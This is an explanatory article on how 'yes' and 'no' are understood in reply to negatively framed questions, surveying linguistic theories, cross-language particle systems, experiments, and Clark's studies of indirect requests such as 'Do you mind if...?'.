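# Negatively framed yes/no questions and what a "yes" to them means

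## What can "yes" mean after a negative question?

A polar question asks whether a proposition is true or false, and can be answered with "yes" or "no", which linguists call response particles. In reply to "Do you agree?", "yes" means "I agree" and "no" means "I do not agree". These meanings are clear to English speakers, but "yes" is ambiguous in reply to "Do you not agree?", where it may mean either "I agree" or "I do not agree".

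This matters whenever someone counts the answers. Survey researchers turn "yes" and "no" into percentages, and researchers now ask language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, the same kind of question. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) describes the usual procedure with models, which is to count "yes" as endorsement and "no" as rejection, then compare the totals across models and languages. If "yes" can mean either of two opposite things, these totals can show the opposite of what the answers meant.

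People use "yes" and "no" in two consistent ways. In the polarity mapping, "yes" means the positive sentence is true, whether or not the question contained "not". In the agreement mapping, "yes" confirms the sentence as worded in the question, including its "not". Under the two mappings, answers to "Do you not agree?" have the following meanings.

| Reply to "Do you not agree?" | Meaning "I agree" | Meaning "I do not agree" |
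|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | polarity mapping | agreement mapping |
| "No" | agreement mapping | polarity mapping |

Each mapping uses two of the four cells, and the two share none. A listener who knows which mapping the speaker uses can therefore recover the answer, while one who assumes the wrong mapping gets the opposite answer every time. Asking more people does not help, because consistent reversals do not average out.

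A "yes" to a question without "not" is unambiguous, because confirming the sentence also affirms the positive sentence. Espinal and Tubau (2019), in *Response systems*, a review of research on short answers, cite the generalization that languages answer positive questions in the same way but negative questions in different ways. Linguists have traditionally classed English as a polarity-based language and Japanese as a truth-based one, where "truth-based" is their usual term for the agreement mapping. A Japanese speaker who answers a neutral negative question with *hai* ("yes") confirms the negative. German and French have an extra particle for rejecting a negative, *doch* and *si*, so a German speaker who answers "Do you not agree?" with *doch* can only mean that they agree. However, Espinal and Tubau conclude from the experiments they review that no language is purely of one type.

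In English, "yes" after a negative question can introduce either a positive or a negative answer. Goodhue and Wagner, in *Intonation, yes and no*, list four possible replies to "Is Jane not coming?": "Yes, she is", "No, she is", "Yes, she isn't" and "No, she isn't". Speakers prefer some of these to others. After "Is Jane coming?", only "Yes, she is" and "No, she isn't" are normally acceptable. Goodhue and Wagner call the particles "interchangeable" after a negative question. They avoid the word "ambiguous" because theorists dispute whether "yes" itself has two meanings or the negative question supplies two propositions that "yes" can refer to. On either account, someone who hears only "yes" can't be sure from the word alone whether Jane is coming.

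### The kinds of negative

A negatively framed question is a yes/no question that contains a negative. The negative is explicit if it is a negating word such as "not", and implicit if it is part of the meaning of another word, such as "oppose", "forbid" or "wrong". These kinds of negative affect the meaning of a "yes" quite differently.

The case in the table has "not" after the subject, as in "Is she not coming?". Speakers use this form when something in the situation suggests the negative answer. In an example from Goodhue (2022), *Isn't there more than one way to bias a polar question?*, someone has spent eight hours in a windowless office when a colleague walks in rubbing his hands together and complaining about the weather. The office worker can naturally ask him, "Is it not nice out?", even without a prior opinion about the weather.

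"Isn't it nice out?" would be odd in that office. With the contracted "not" at the front, the question conveys that the asker believes, or until recently believed, the positive answer, and our office worker had no such belief. The position of "not" also affects what "yes" can mean. According to Goodhue, "Yes" in reply to "Is Jane not here?" can mean that she is here or that she is not, whereas "Yes" in reply to "Isn't Jane here?" can only mean that she is. By the same rule, "Don't you agree?" is much less likely to get an ambiguous "yes" than "Do you not agree?", although many people would think the first is just a contraction of the second.

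The position may matter because, as Goodhue argues, the fronted "n't" is not part of the proposition that the question is about. He supports this with several tests. One uses a parenthesis: "Did Zoe not win, as Joy predicted?" can imply that Joy predicted a defeat, but "Didn't Zoe win, as Joy predicted?" can only imply that she predicted a win, so the parenthesis in the second question has no negative sentence to refer to. Another test uses "until". "Discover" needs a negation before it will combine with "until", so English speakers accept "Liv didn't discover the thief until nine" but reject "Liv discovered the thief until nine". Goodhue finds "Did Liv not discover the thief until nine?" acceptable and "Didn't Liv discover the thief until nine?" unacceptable, just as if the "n't" were absent. If he is right, a "yes" after a fronted "n't" has no negative proposition to confirm, so the agreement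 mapping cannot apply.

The rule has exceptions. Goodhue and Wagner claim it only for American English, and they add that people can sometimes take "Is Jane not coming?" to mean "Isn't Jane coming?", which would make its "yes" unambiguous too. Espinal and Tubau argue that "Didn't you read the newspaper either?" contains a genuine negation, and that a bare "Yes" sounds wrong in reply while "Yes, I did" sounds right. Goodhue doubts that such examples prove much about the fronted "n't", since "either" may itself be responsible. He and the other American speakers he consulted find such questions unacceptable or nearly so, though a few British speakers accepted them. The rule seems reasonably secure for American speakers when the question doesn't contain "either".

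A question with an implicit negative, such as "Do you oppose the plan?", contains no "not" and is grammatically positive, so "yes" means "I oppose the plan" under both mappings. But this "yes" has the opposite meaning to a "yes" to "Do you support the plan?", so anyone comparing answers to the two questions has to reverse one set. The choice between such opposite terms is called the question's keying. Huang and colleagues asked the models each question in both keyings, for instance whether what a character did was wrong and whether it was right.

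Saying "no" to one term is weaker than saying "yes" to its opposite. A person with no view of the plan can truthfully answer "no" to both "Do you support it?" and "Do you oppose it?", so a rule that records his second "no" as support attributes to him an opinion he doesn't hold. Similarly, "I do not agree" is weaker than "I disagree". The two mappings also differ again when a question adds an explicit negative to the implicit one. After "Do you not oppose the plan?", "yes" means "I oppose it" under the polarity mapping and "I do not oppose it" under the agreement mapping. The verb "mind" is also an implicit negative, but politeness creates separate problems for "Do you mind if I sit here?"

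Finally, some words are not negative themselves but favour negative surroundings. The common ones are "any", "ever" and "either", along with idioms such as "lift a finger". They can affect which answer the asker seems to expect, but they do not change what "yes" means. Espinal and Tubau compare "Haven't you written some novels?", which leads one to expect "Yes, I have", with "Haven't you written any novels?", which leads one to expect "No, I haven't". The same effect can occur without "not", as in "Is John ever going to help Mary?", which suggests that he probably is not. A "yes" to that question still means that he is going to help her, because the question is built on a positive sentence.

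Linguists call these words negative polarity items. The term has caused some confusion, because people who write about questionnaires or prompts may use "negative polarity" for any question that sounds negative. The phrase also has a second technical use. In a definition that Goodhue and Wagner take from earlier work by Roelofsen and Farkas, a sentence has negative polarity if negation is the operator with the widest scope, meaning that the "not" applies to everything else in the sentence. "She is not coming" has negative polarity in this sense. "I oppose the plan" does not, despite its hostile meaning, and neither does "Is John ever going to help Mary?". Calling all of these "negative polarity questions" obscures the distinction that determines whether a "yes" has one possible meaning or two.

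### Three causes of a misread answer

Suppose a clinic's form asks patients on the morning of an operation, "Have you not eaten since midnight?", with a "yes" box on the left and a "no" box on the right. The clerk who reads the forms takes "yes" to mean that the patient has fasted. Three patients have had breakfast, and all three tick "yes".

- Anna skims the form and overlooks the "not". She believes that the question was "Have you eaten since midnight?" and answers that question correctly. Hers is a missed negation.
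- Ben has two pages of boxes in front of him and ticks the left-hand one all the way down. His answer comes from a preference for a word or a position, and would have been the same if the question had asked the reverse.
- Carla reads every word. She means "Yes, I have eaten", which is a perfectly good reply under the polarity mapping. The clerk uses the agreement mapping and takes her to have fasted.

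The clerk now has three identical ticks and three wrong entries, but the causes call for different repairs. Putting the "not" in bold might help Anna but wouldn't help Carla, who saw it. Swapping the two boxes on half of the forms would expose Ben's preference if he favors the left-hand box. If he favors the word "yes", the clinic would have to ask the opposite question as well. Survey researchers use "acquiescence" to mean a tendency to answer "yes" or "agree" regardless of the question's content. Huang and colleagues also distinguish preferences for "no", for the option listed second, and for the term named in the question. Carla understood the question and has no bad habit to correct. Her entry is wrong because of the rule the clerk uses to interpret her answer.

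A form with more questions would probably identify Ben, whose answers would soon contradict one another, but it would not separate Anna from Carla. A person who uses the polarity mapping answers a question containing "not" with the same particle she would use if the "not" were absent, and so does a person who overlooks the "not". As long as they reply with bare particles, a careful user of the polarity mapping and a habitual skimmer will therefore agree on every such question.

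A longer reply carries more information. Enfield, Stivers and colleagues (2018) compared answers to polar questions in conversations in fourteen languages and found that all of them allow both a bare particle (or a nod) and a reply that repeats some or all of the question. The repeated part is itself positive or negative, so it settles what the particle leaves open. If someone answers "Do you not agree?" with "Yes, I do", she has said that she agrees, which rules out the agreement mapping. Her reply still has two possible explanations, since someone who had overlooked the "not" would also say "Yes, I do". It doesn't quite rule out a wish to please either, because people can give a longer reply for that reason too.

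"Yes, I don't" would be more informative. It fits only the agreement mapping, and a person who thought the question was "Do you agree?" would be unlikely to say it. But many speakers avoid this reply. Goodhue and Wagner cite the grammarians Huddleston and Pullum, who reject "Yes it isn't" as a single clause, and they consider the possibility that such replies are two utterances in a row. A person who does not agree can also say "No, I don't", which, like "Yes, I do", is compatible with both the polarity mapping and a missed "not".

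A bare "Yes" and a longer reply such as "Yes, he does" can mean opposite things, so it would be a mistake to fill in the missing words from one's own habits. Espinal and Tubau discuss the case of someone who sees John decline a cup of coffee and asks, "Does he not drink coffee?" Some English speakers understand a bare "Yes" to mean that he does not drink it, while others find it incomplete and want a clause after it. "Yes, he does" plainly means that he drinks coffee, which is the opposite of what the first group understands by "Yes" alone.

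Huang and colleagues centered their study of language models on this gap between the particle and the sentence. They use the term "readout" for the combination of a question form, a required form of answer and a rule for reading the reply. They read the same replies under two rules, one based only on the opening word and the other on what the whole sentence asserts. Since the replies are identical, any difference between the two results must come from how they are read.

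## How do speakers choose between yes and no?

How a speaker chooses between yes and no depends first on her language. Espinal and Tubau compare languages using a scheme Emily Pope proposed in the 1970s, which classifies an answer as positive or negative and as agreeing or disagreeing with the sentence in the question. The positive answer "she is" agrees with "Is Jane coming?" but disagrees with "Is Jane not coming?", and the negative answer "she isn't" does the reverse. A language with two particles has to divide these four kinds of answer between them.

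Besides the languages that go by polarity or by agreement, a third group has a reversing particle, which speakers use mainly for the positive answer that disagrees. The table shows how speakers of five languages can reply to a negative question.

| Language | Negative question | Reply with the negative meaning | Reply with the positive meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | *Ano hito wa Rondon ni inai no desu ka?* ("Is he not in London?") | *hai* ("yes") | *iie* ("no") |
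| Swedish | *Kommer hon inte?* ("Is she not coming?") | *nej* ("no") | *jo* (reversing particle) |
| French | *Elle ne vient pas ?* ("Is she not coming?") | *non* ("no") | *si* (reversing particle) |
| German | *Raucht Bill nicht?* ("Does Bill not smoke?") | *ja* ("yes") or *nein* ("no") | *doch* (reversing particle) |
| Russian | *Tebe ne holodno?* ("Are you not cold?") | *net* ("no") | no particle, only *Holodno* ("Cold", meaning "I am cold") |

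Linguists usually class Korean with Japanese. A Korean speaker who hears *An wa?* ("Not coming?") can reply *Eung, an wa* ("Yes, not coming"). The German row follows *Response Particles* (Claus, Meijer and colleagues, 2017), which lists *ja* and *nein* with the same meaning.

Swedish, which linguists often cite as a polarity-based language, only partly fits that description. Its speakers confirm the negative with *nej*, as expected, but they give the positive answer with *jo*. A purely polarity-based language would use its ordinary "yes", which in Swedish is *ja*. Espinal and Tubau accordingly list the Scandinavian *jo* with German *doch* and French *si*.

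Four of the five languages treat the answer in the last column differently from the others. Pope observed that when a language makes some answer difficult to give, it is usually this one, because the speaker has to affirm something and contradict what the question led people to expect. Speakers of languages without a reversing particle often use intonation and gesture. Espinal and Tubau cite experiments in which Catalan and Russian speakers used a special intonation to reject a negative, and Mandarin speakers used a higher pitch together with head nods.

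The meaning of "yes" can change even within one language. In Italian, *sì* ("yes") after the ordinary question "Am I not to spray the begonias with insecticide?" means that the asker should spray them. If the asker moves "the begonias" to the front and stresses it, *sì* means that the asker should not. Servidio and colleagues, whose experiment Espinal and Tubau describe, call this pattern exceptional. Someone who knows how Italians usually answer could therefore still record an Italian respondent's answer incorrectly.

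English has no reversing particle. It also fits neither of the two-particle patterns, since its speakers accept both "Yes, she isn't" and "No, she isn't", though not equally.

### Three accounts of one "yes"

"Yes" can mean that Jane isn't coming when it answers "Is Jane not coming?", but not when it answers "Is Jane coming?" Goodhue and Wagner review several explanations for this difference, three of which have shaped most of the later experiments.

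Kramer and Rawlins hold that a bare "yes" or "no" is the audible part of a longer sentence. Speakers often leave out words that a listener can recover (ellipsis), provided the missing words match something already said. The question contains the clause "she is not coming", so the full reply is "Yes, she is not coming". Kramer and Rawlins also hold that the clause after "no" must contain a negation, while the clause after "yes" need not. "She is not coming" contains one, so "no" can introduce it too, and both answers confirm that she is not coming.

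Positive replies are harder to explain on this account. "No, she IS" contains no negation for "no" to go with, so Kramer and Rawlins suppose that English has a second "no", which works like *doch* and requires stress on "is". Speakers cannot leave out a word they have to stress, so this "no" never stands alone. Goodhue and Wagner think the account also rules out a bare positive "yes", because the question contains no positive clause for the missing words to match. If so, the account implies that a bare "yes" to "Is Jane not coming?" can only mean that she isn't.

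Two other accounts grew partly out of dissatisfaction with this one. Their proponents point out that if "yes" has no requirements of its own, a person could answer the positive question "Is Jane coming?" with "Yes, she isn't", which English speakers find unnatural.

Krifka compares "yes" and "no" to the word "that". If Ann tells Bob "You didn't win the jackpot", Bob can reply "I expected that" or "I didn't expect that". In the first reply "that" most likely refers to his not winning, and in the second to his winning. Ann's sentence supplies both propositions, a negative one and the positive one inside it. In Krifka's view, "yes" and "no" also refer to propositions, with "yes" asserting the proposition and "no" asserting its negation. "Is Jane not coming?" supplies two propositions, so each particle can have two meanings. When both particles refer to "Jane is coming", the result is the polarity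 mapping, and when both refer to "Jane is not coming", it is the agreement mapping. "Is Jane coming?" supplies only the positive proposition, so neither particle is ambiguous.

Krifka also explains why people prefer some replies to others. Speakers would rather refer to the more salient proposition, and they would rather not disagree. He takes the positive proposition to be usually the more salient one, because people seldom deny something unless it has already come up. To confirm that Jane isn't coming, a speaker can say "no", which denies the salient proposition, or "yes", which refers to the less salient one and is therefore second-best. "Yes" should be a better reply when the conversation has already been about negatives. In Krifka's example, someone asks which mountains on a list the climber Reinhold Messner did not climb, someone else says that he did not climb Cotopaxi, and the first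 person replies "Yes".

Independent evidence suggests that particles can refer to different propositions in one sentence. Goodhue and Wagner imagine two people arguing about whether John is home. A third says, "I know Mary believes John is home." Either of the two can reply "No, he isn't", "No, she doesn't" or "No, you don't", and each "no" denies a different proposition. Goodhue and Wagner conclude that any adequate theory must allow for this.

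They are less convinced by another part of Krifka's account, which treats "No, she doesn't" as two separate utterances. English speakers can say it in one continuous tune, but not "She doesn't, she's vegetarian", which is two utterances. This objection doesn't undermine his explanation of the ambiguity, because one could treat the particle as part of the following sentence and still keep the two propositions.

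Roelofsen and Farkas (2015) think instead that the English particles "yes" and "no" can each mark an answer in two ways. "Yes" can mark it as positive or as agreeing with the earlier sentence, and "no" can mark it as negative or as reversing that sentence. A particle is acceptable if at least one of its marks fits the answer. The answer "she isn't" to "Is Jane not coming?" is negative and agrees, so both "no" and "yes" are acceptable. The answer "she is" is positive and reverses, so both are acceptable again. After "Is Jane coming?", only one particle is acceptable for each answer. "She is" is positive and agrees, so it takes "yes", and "she isn't" is negative and reverses, so it takes "no".

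Roelofsen and Farkas add that speakers have a greater need to express the less ordinary features of a response. Being negative is less ordinary than agreeing, so a speaker who confirms a negative sentence should prefer "no" to "yes". Krifka makes the same prediction for different reasons. Roelofsen and Farkas also assume that reversing what was said and being negative form a natural pair. Goodhue and Wagner question this because the reasoning comes from the study of speech sounds, where two unusual features are the least likely to occur together.

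### High and low negation

All three accounts concern questions with "not" after the subject, a position linguists call low negation. In "Isn't she coming?" the negation is high, because it has moved to the front with the verb. Ladd (1981) started the discussion of this ambiguity by observing that people can use such a question for two purposes.

In one of his examples, which Espinal and Tubau reproduce, Kathleen arrives hungry in Ithaca to visit Bob, who offers to go and find some food. She asks, "Yeah, isn't there a vegetarian restaurant around here?" She believes there is one and wants Bob to confirm it. In the other example, Bob is visiting friends in Chicago and wants to take them out to dinner, but they tell him there isn't really any place to go in the neighborhood. He replies, "Oh, really, isn't there a vegetarian restaurant around here?" Bob had also expected one, but he is now checking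 the inference that there is none.

Ladd argued that the negation is outside the proposition in Kathleen's question and inside it in Bob's. Adding "too" or "either" can bring out the difference. A speaker uses "Isn't Jane coming too?" to check a belief that she is coming, and "Isn't Jane coming either?" to check a new inference that she is not.

In Krifka's later analysis of the outside reading, as in Goodhue's, a "yes" has no negative proposition to confirm. Krifka takes "n't" to apply to the act of asserting, so Kathleen is roughly asking whether Bob would decline to assert that there is a vegetarian restaurant nearby.

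A question's form does not fully determine how people interpret it. People sometimes hear low negation as if it were high, an observation Goodhue and Wagner credit to Romero and Han (2004) among others. Speakers can also use the fronted form to check a negative inference, as Bob does. In speech, intonation may help. Arnhold et al. (2020) collected about 765 utterances each in English and German, in situations where a speaker's earlier belief could conflict with what the other person had just implied. The English speakers preferred high negation when there was a conflict and used intonation, which a printed question lacks, to show whose proposition they were checking. The German speakers mostly used high negation for their own proposition and low negation for the other person's.

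### What English speakers prefer

Most of the experiments on particles have tested replies to assertions, such as "Bill doesn't smoke", and such replies may not work exactly like replies to questions. On Krifka's account, a "yes" should confirm a negative more readily after an assertion than after a question, because a person who asserts something has committed himself to it, and contradicting him is harder than giving an unexpected answer to his question.

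In *Polarity particles and the anatomy of n-words*, Brasoveanu, Farkas and Roelofsen tested how 53 undergraduates agreed with assertions. For each sentence, the students chose between a reply beginning with "yes" and one beginning with "no", both of which agreed with it. After "This substance will prevent the clay from twisting", for example, the choices were "Yes, it will" and "No, it will". The students almost always chose "yes" when the sentence was positive. When it was negative and had an ordinary subject such as "the government representatives", they usually chose "no", and the estimated probability of a "yes" was 0.16.

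The preference depended on the subject of the sentence. With "at most six volunteers did not sign up", the probability of "yes" rose to 0.78, and with "exactly six" it was 0.80. With "some" it was 0.47. Brasoveanu and colleagues had no explanation for this. *Puzzling response particles* (Claus, Meijer and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the "not" in such sentences applies only to part of the sentence, so people answer as if the whole were positive. If this is right, the presence of a "not" is a poor guide to how people will use "no", because it also matters how much of the sentence the "not" applies to.

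A second experiment with the same number of students tested "none" and "never", as in "The Neanderthals never crossed the Mediterranean". The probability of an agreeing "yes" was 0.33, compared with 0.96 for positive sentences containing "some". "None" and "never" thus behave like "not", so "yes" and "no" can probably each mean the same two things in reply to "Has she never smoked?" as in reply to "Has she not smoked?" Words that are negative only in meaning, such as "failed", do not have this effect. Brasoveanu and colleagues point out that people can agree with "Susan didn't pass the exam" by saying "No, she didn't pass", but nobody agrees with "Susan failed the exam" by saying "No, she failed".

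In Goodhue and Wagner's experiment on questions, participants read a short story, heard a recorded question, spoke a scripted reply and rated the reply's naturalness from 1 to 5. In one story, the participant is an office worker who is still at her desk at 4:07, although her boss's presentation was due to start at 4. A colleague knocks and asks, "Are you not coming to the presentation?" In one version, she has lost track of time and wants to go. In the other, she finds these presentations boring and plans to skip it. Goodhue and Wagner recruited 30 native speakers of North American English, mostly students, and excluded seven for technical reasons.

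For the worker who wants to go, participants found "Yes, I'm coming" and "No, I'm coming" equally natural. For the worker who plans to stay at her desk, they preferred "No, I'm not coming" to "Yes, I'm not coming", which had a median rating of 3. This preference for "no" fits both Krifka's account and Roelofsen and Farkas's account. The good ratings for "No, I'm coming" fit only Roelofsen and Farkas's account. Krifka expects this reply to be the worst of the four because it both refers to the less salient proposition and disagrees.

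The middling rating for "Yes, I'm not coming" is also evidence against a variant of the ellipsis account. Holmberg proposes that "Is Jane not coming?" has two grammatical structures, which look and sound the same. A confirming "yes" is perfectly natural under one and impossible under the other. Ratings should then have clustered at the top and bottom of the scale, but most participants consistently rated "Yes, I'm not coming" somewhat worse than the other replies.

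Goodhue and Wagner repeated the test with 22 people, using "You're not coming to the presentation?" and replacing "yes" with "yeah". They had thought "yeah" might be a better way to confirm a negative, but participants still preferred "no". A third group of 33 people said only "yeah" or "no", with a stage direction giving the intended meaning. In this version, both particles seemed less natural when they had to mean "I'm coming". Speakers apparently prefer to add the clause when they mean this.

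### What English listeners understand

Listeners don't always take a bare "yes" as confirming the negative. Goodhue and Wagner played bare "yes" and "no" answers from the first experiment to 25 new participants, with stories that left open whether the character was coming. After a negative question, these listeners took "yes" to mean "I'm coming" in 53% of trials and "no" to mean it in 30%.

Both figures are hard to reconcile with the theories. Kramer and Rawlins, like Holmberg, allow a bare "yes" only the negative meaning, yet the listeners chose the positive one about half the time. Krifka expects a bare "no" to be unambiguously negative, but it wasn't. Roelofsen and Farkas allow bare particles to be ambiguous, with a preference for the negative meaning. But they also claim that a positive reply needs a following clause with stress on the verb, and the listeners had no such clause.

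The speaker's intonation made a larger difference than the choice of particle. When people contradict what a situation suggests, they often use a tune called the contradiction contour, which starts high, falls and rises at the end. Goodhue and Wagner argue that a speaker can use it only if something in the context counts as evidence against what she is saying. For the worker at 4:07, the evidence is that she is still at her desk. The tune does not depend on the word "not". After the positive question "Are you coming to the presentation?", participants used it on "I'm coming" in 36% of "No, I'm coming" replies, but on "I'm not coming" in only 2% of "No, I'm not coming" replies.

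In replies to negative questions, speakers also used the contradiction contour almost only for positive answers. Goodhue, Pickett and Wagner, in *English reverse prosody in yes-no responses*, had already found this pattern in replies to negative assertions. The listeners took a particle to mean "I'm coming" in 65% of trials when it had the contradiction contour, but in only 26% when it had the falling tune of an ordinary statement.

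The contour probably also affected the 53% for "yes". It was much more common in the recordings the listeners heard than in the earlier experiments, where speakers used it on only 17% of their particles. With a more typical mixture of tunes, the listeners would probably have taken "yes" as negative more often. A written "yes" has no tune, and it isn't obvious which of the two a reader will imagine.

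Even with the contour, a third of the interpretations were negative. Goodhue and Wagner's explanation is that a situation can contain evidence on both sides. Suppose Ann always thought Ben was left-handed, and now sees him writing with his right hand. She asks, "Are you not left-handed?" If he is, his answer contradicts what she has just seen, and if he isn't, it contradicts what she used to believe, so he can use the contour in either case.

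### Two kinds of German speaker

German looks easier, because speakers use *doch* for the positive reply to a negative sentence. It is less clear whether they confirm the negative with *ja* or with *nein*. Roelofsen and Farkas predicted *nein* in every context, while Krifka predicted it except when the context makes the negative proposition salient.

In *Particle responses to negated assertions*, Meijer, Claus and colleagues tested these predictions with 48 students in Berlin, all native speakers. The students read short dialogues and rated the replies from 1 ("very bad") to 7 ("very good"). In one dialogue, a couple are chatting about their garden, and one remarks that the gardener hasn't sown the lawn yet. The other replies with *ja* or *nein*, followed by a full sentence confirming or rejecting the remark. To vary the salience, the researchers introduced the conversation as being about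 either what the gardener had already done or what he hadn't done yet. The mean ratings were as follows.

| Reply to "The gardener hasn't sown the lawn yet" | Context | *Ja* | *Nein* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "he hasn't" | what he has done | 5.91 | 4.30 |
| "he hasn't" | what he hasn't done | 6.26 | 4.96 |
| "he has" | what he has done | 2.16 | 5.24 |
| "he has" | what he hasn't done | 2.06 | 5.44 |

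The top two rows contradict both predictions, since *ja* did better than *nein* as a confirmation. The context didn't change the preference either. Goodhue and Wagner later also found no sign, in a similar English reading experiment, that the polarity of the preceding context affects which particle people prefer, which is further evidence against this part of Krifka's account.

A second German experiment tested *ja* and *nein* on their own, with a story that made clear what the speaker knew. The 24 participants with usable data gave *ja* mean ratings of 5.83 and 5.99 in the two contexts, and *nein* 4.31 and 4.17. So the surprising preference for *ja* did not depend on a full sentence following the particle.

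These averages combine two groups of speakers. About 70% of the participants in the two experiments rated *ja* higher on average as a confirmation of the negative, and nearly all of the others rated *nein* higher. Most had a fairly strong preference. In a small pilot study where people produced replies instead of rating them, each participant also clearly favored one particle, and most favored *ja*. Claus and colleagues report the same division, but their four experiments include the two just described, so their results are not a fully independent replication.

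Meijer and colleagues suggest that the majority choose between *ja* and *nein* by agreement, while the minority choose by polarity. In Roelofsen and Farkas's terms, *ja* marks agreement for the first group and a positive answer for the second. *Polarity particles revisited* (Farkas and Roelofsen 2019) has since developed this idea into a full account of the German results. Meijer and colleagues also show how Krifka's theory could accommodate the two groups. The majority may find the negative proposition more salient because the whole sentence expresses it. The minority may find both propositions equally salient and avoid *ja* because it could mean either. All of these explanations were fitted to the results afterwards, so the division doesn't count as a successful prediction for any of them.

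Whatever explains the division, it limits what one can infer from a person's language. Two Germans who both believe that the gardener has not sown the lawn may confirm it with opposite words, each consistent in their own habit. The trouble comes from *nein*. The majority group found it fairly acceptable as a way of saying "he has", with a mean rating of 5.00, or 4.49 when *nein* stood alone. The minority's mean ratings were 3.47 and 2.01. A speaker from the majority may therefore use a bare *nein* to contradict a negative, but a speaker from the minority is very unlikely to.

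*Ja* is safer, since participants rated it at about 2 as a way of saying "he has". *Doch* is safer still. When Meijer and colleagues added it to the choices in another experiment, participants rated it 6.76 for that meaning, against 3.84 for *nein* and 1.81 for *ja*. German speakers who want to contradict a negative will therefore usually say *doch*, which has no other use in that position. All of these ratings are for replies to assertions, and Krifka's point about the downside of disagreeing is a reason not to assume they would hold for questions.

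## Why is "Do you mind if...?" hard to answer with yes?

A passenger on a train asks the woman next to him, "Do you mind if I open the window?", and she says "Yes." To mind something is to object to it, so the verb is an implicit negative, and taken literally her answer means that he should leave the window shut. But many people say "yes" to this question when they mean "go ahead", so he may not be sure which she means.

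"Do you mind if I open the window?" is hard to answer with "yes" because it asks whether the listener objects and also asks for permission. Someone who would like the window open answers "no" to "Do you object?" but "yes" to "May I open it?" The polarity and agreement mappings do not explain the difficulty, because the question contains no "not", so "yes" means "I mind" under both.

Linguists call this an indirect request, which a speaker makes by asking or stating something else. Most indirect requests cause no such confusion. In *Explicit Indirection*, Lepore and Stone discuss the stock example "Can you pass the salt?", to which a person might reply "No, sorry, I can't reach it" or "Of course. Here it is." Someone who says "no" here both denies that he can pass the salt and declines to pass it, so the asker doesn't need to know whether he is answering the literal question or the request.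 With "Do you mind if...?", the asker does need to know, because "yes" is an objection if it answers the literal question and permission if it answers the request.

A few added words usually settle the matter.

| Reply to "Do you mind if I open the window?" | What the particle answers | What the passenger should do |
|---|---|---|
| "No, go ahead" | whether she objects | open it |
| "Yes, sure" | whether he may | open it |
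| "Yes, I do" | whether she objects | leave it shut |
| "No, please don't" | whether he may | leave it shut |
| "Yes" | unclear | unclear |

When someone asks "Do you mind if I open the window?", the reply "Yes, I do" repeats the "do" in "Do you mind", so it answers the literal question. "Yes, you can" answers an unspoken "Can I?" instead, and everyone would still understand it. Gestures also help. If the listener nods towards the window while saying "yes", the person who asked can open it.

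### Clark's telephone calls

Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, argues that a person who makes an indirect request means both the question and the request, but does not always want an answer to the question. Suppose Bob has been looking up square roots in a table for Ann, and she says, "Now can you tell me the square root of 10?" She knows he can, and phrases it as a question only to be polite. If Bob is sitting in an armchair with a newspaper when she asks, she may really doubt that he can. Clark calls the question "pro forma" in the first case and serious in the second. He expects people to answer a serious question as well as comply ("Yes, it's 3.16"), but only to comply with a pro forma one ("It's 3.16").

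To test this, Clark had a young woman telephone 950 businesses in the San Francisco area over five experiments, make one request in each call and write down the reply. In the first experiment, she asked small shops when they closed, using each of five wordings with 30 shops. The table gives the results for three of these wordings, leaving out the few replies he could not classify.

| Request | "Yes" or "no" only | "Yes" or "no", then the closing time | Closing time only |
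|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| "Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight?" | 0% | 23% | 70% |
| "Do you close before seven tonight?" | 13% | 57% | 27% |

Most of the 30 merchants who heard "Would you mind" treated it as a formality, and 21 just gave their closing time. Seven answered the literal question first. The correct answer was "no", since they were evidently willing to tell her, but only one said it. Four said "yes", one "yeah" and one "uh huh", and all six then told her when they closed.

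Seven people is a small sample, but Clark also reports an informal test on the Stanford campus, in which 135 students each asked another student, "Would you mind telling me the time?" Thirty-seven of the replies answered the literal question affirmatively and 26 answered it negatively. People rarely refuse to tell someone the time, so most of the students who gave either answer were probably agreeing to the request.

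Clark considers three explanations for the merchants' "yes". They might have recognized a polite request without taking in the question's literal meaning. Clark objects that they should then have treated "Would you mind" like "Could you", to which nobody said "yes" or "no". They might also have found "Would you mind" more polite and answered more fully to return the courtesy. Clark counters with an unpublished experiment on 100 bank clerks, half of whom heard "I'm very sorry to bother you but" before the request. The apology did not make them more likely to answer the literal question.

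Clark prefers the explanation that the merchants were answering an unspoken question, "Will you tell me what time you close tonight?" A willing person answers "yes" to nearly all the other common English forms of request, such as "Can you", "Could you" and "Will you", so a merchant who has to reply quickly can use "yes" for any form of request. Clark suggests that a merchant with more time to think might prefer "No" or "Not at all".

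On this explanation, the merchants' "yes" affirms a proposition other than the literal one, as Carla's does on the clinic's form. But Clark's argument against the first explanation is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that the merchants noticed some difference between "mind" and "could", not that they registered "mind" as negative. A merchant who gathered only that the caller was asking about his willingness would also have said "yes", and his mistake would be closer to that of Anna, who overlooked the "not". The merchants' answers also partly resemble Ben's, since a general habit of saying "yes" to requests is a preference for a word, although a sensible one.

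The calls also differ from the train because the merchants complied by giving the time, so the caller never had to work out what their "yes" meant. None of them replied to "Would you mind" with a bare "yes" or "no". On the train, the man will open the window himself, so he has only the woman's answer to go on. Clark's results therefore show that people say "yes" when they are willing, but not how often a listener misunderstands them.

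### When someone really wants to know

Whether the woman on the train answers the literal question should depend on how seriously she thinks it is meant. Clark's other experiments suggest she might judge this partly by the wording. When his caller asked bank clerks "Can you tell me what the interest is on your regular savings account?", 16% answered the "can you" part, compared with 35% for the less usual "Are you able to tell me". "Do you mind if I" is as idiomatic as "Can you", so people should often treat it as a formality. "Would it upset you if I opened the window?" sounds much more like a real question, and a "yes" to it sounds more like a real objection.

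The asker's apparent reason for asking also matters. Clark's caller asked 100 liquor stores, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" She first told half of them that she wanted to buy some bourbon, and the other half that she had $5 to spend. The second opening made it obvious why she would want a yes or a no, and 67% of the merchants who heard it gave one, compared with 50% of the others. By the same reasoning, a passenger who has just noticed his neighbor's scarf and cough probably wants to know whether she minds, and should take "yes" as an objection.

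"Mind" causes less trouble when the question isn't a request. If an interviewer asks "Would you mind if your neighbor kept chickens?", the respondent has no request to grant, so his "yes" most likely means that he would mind.

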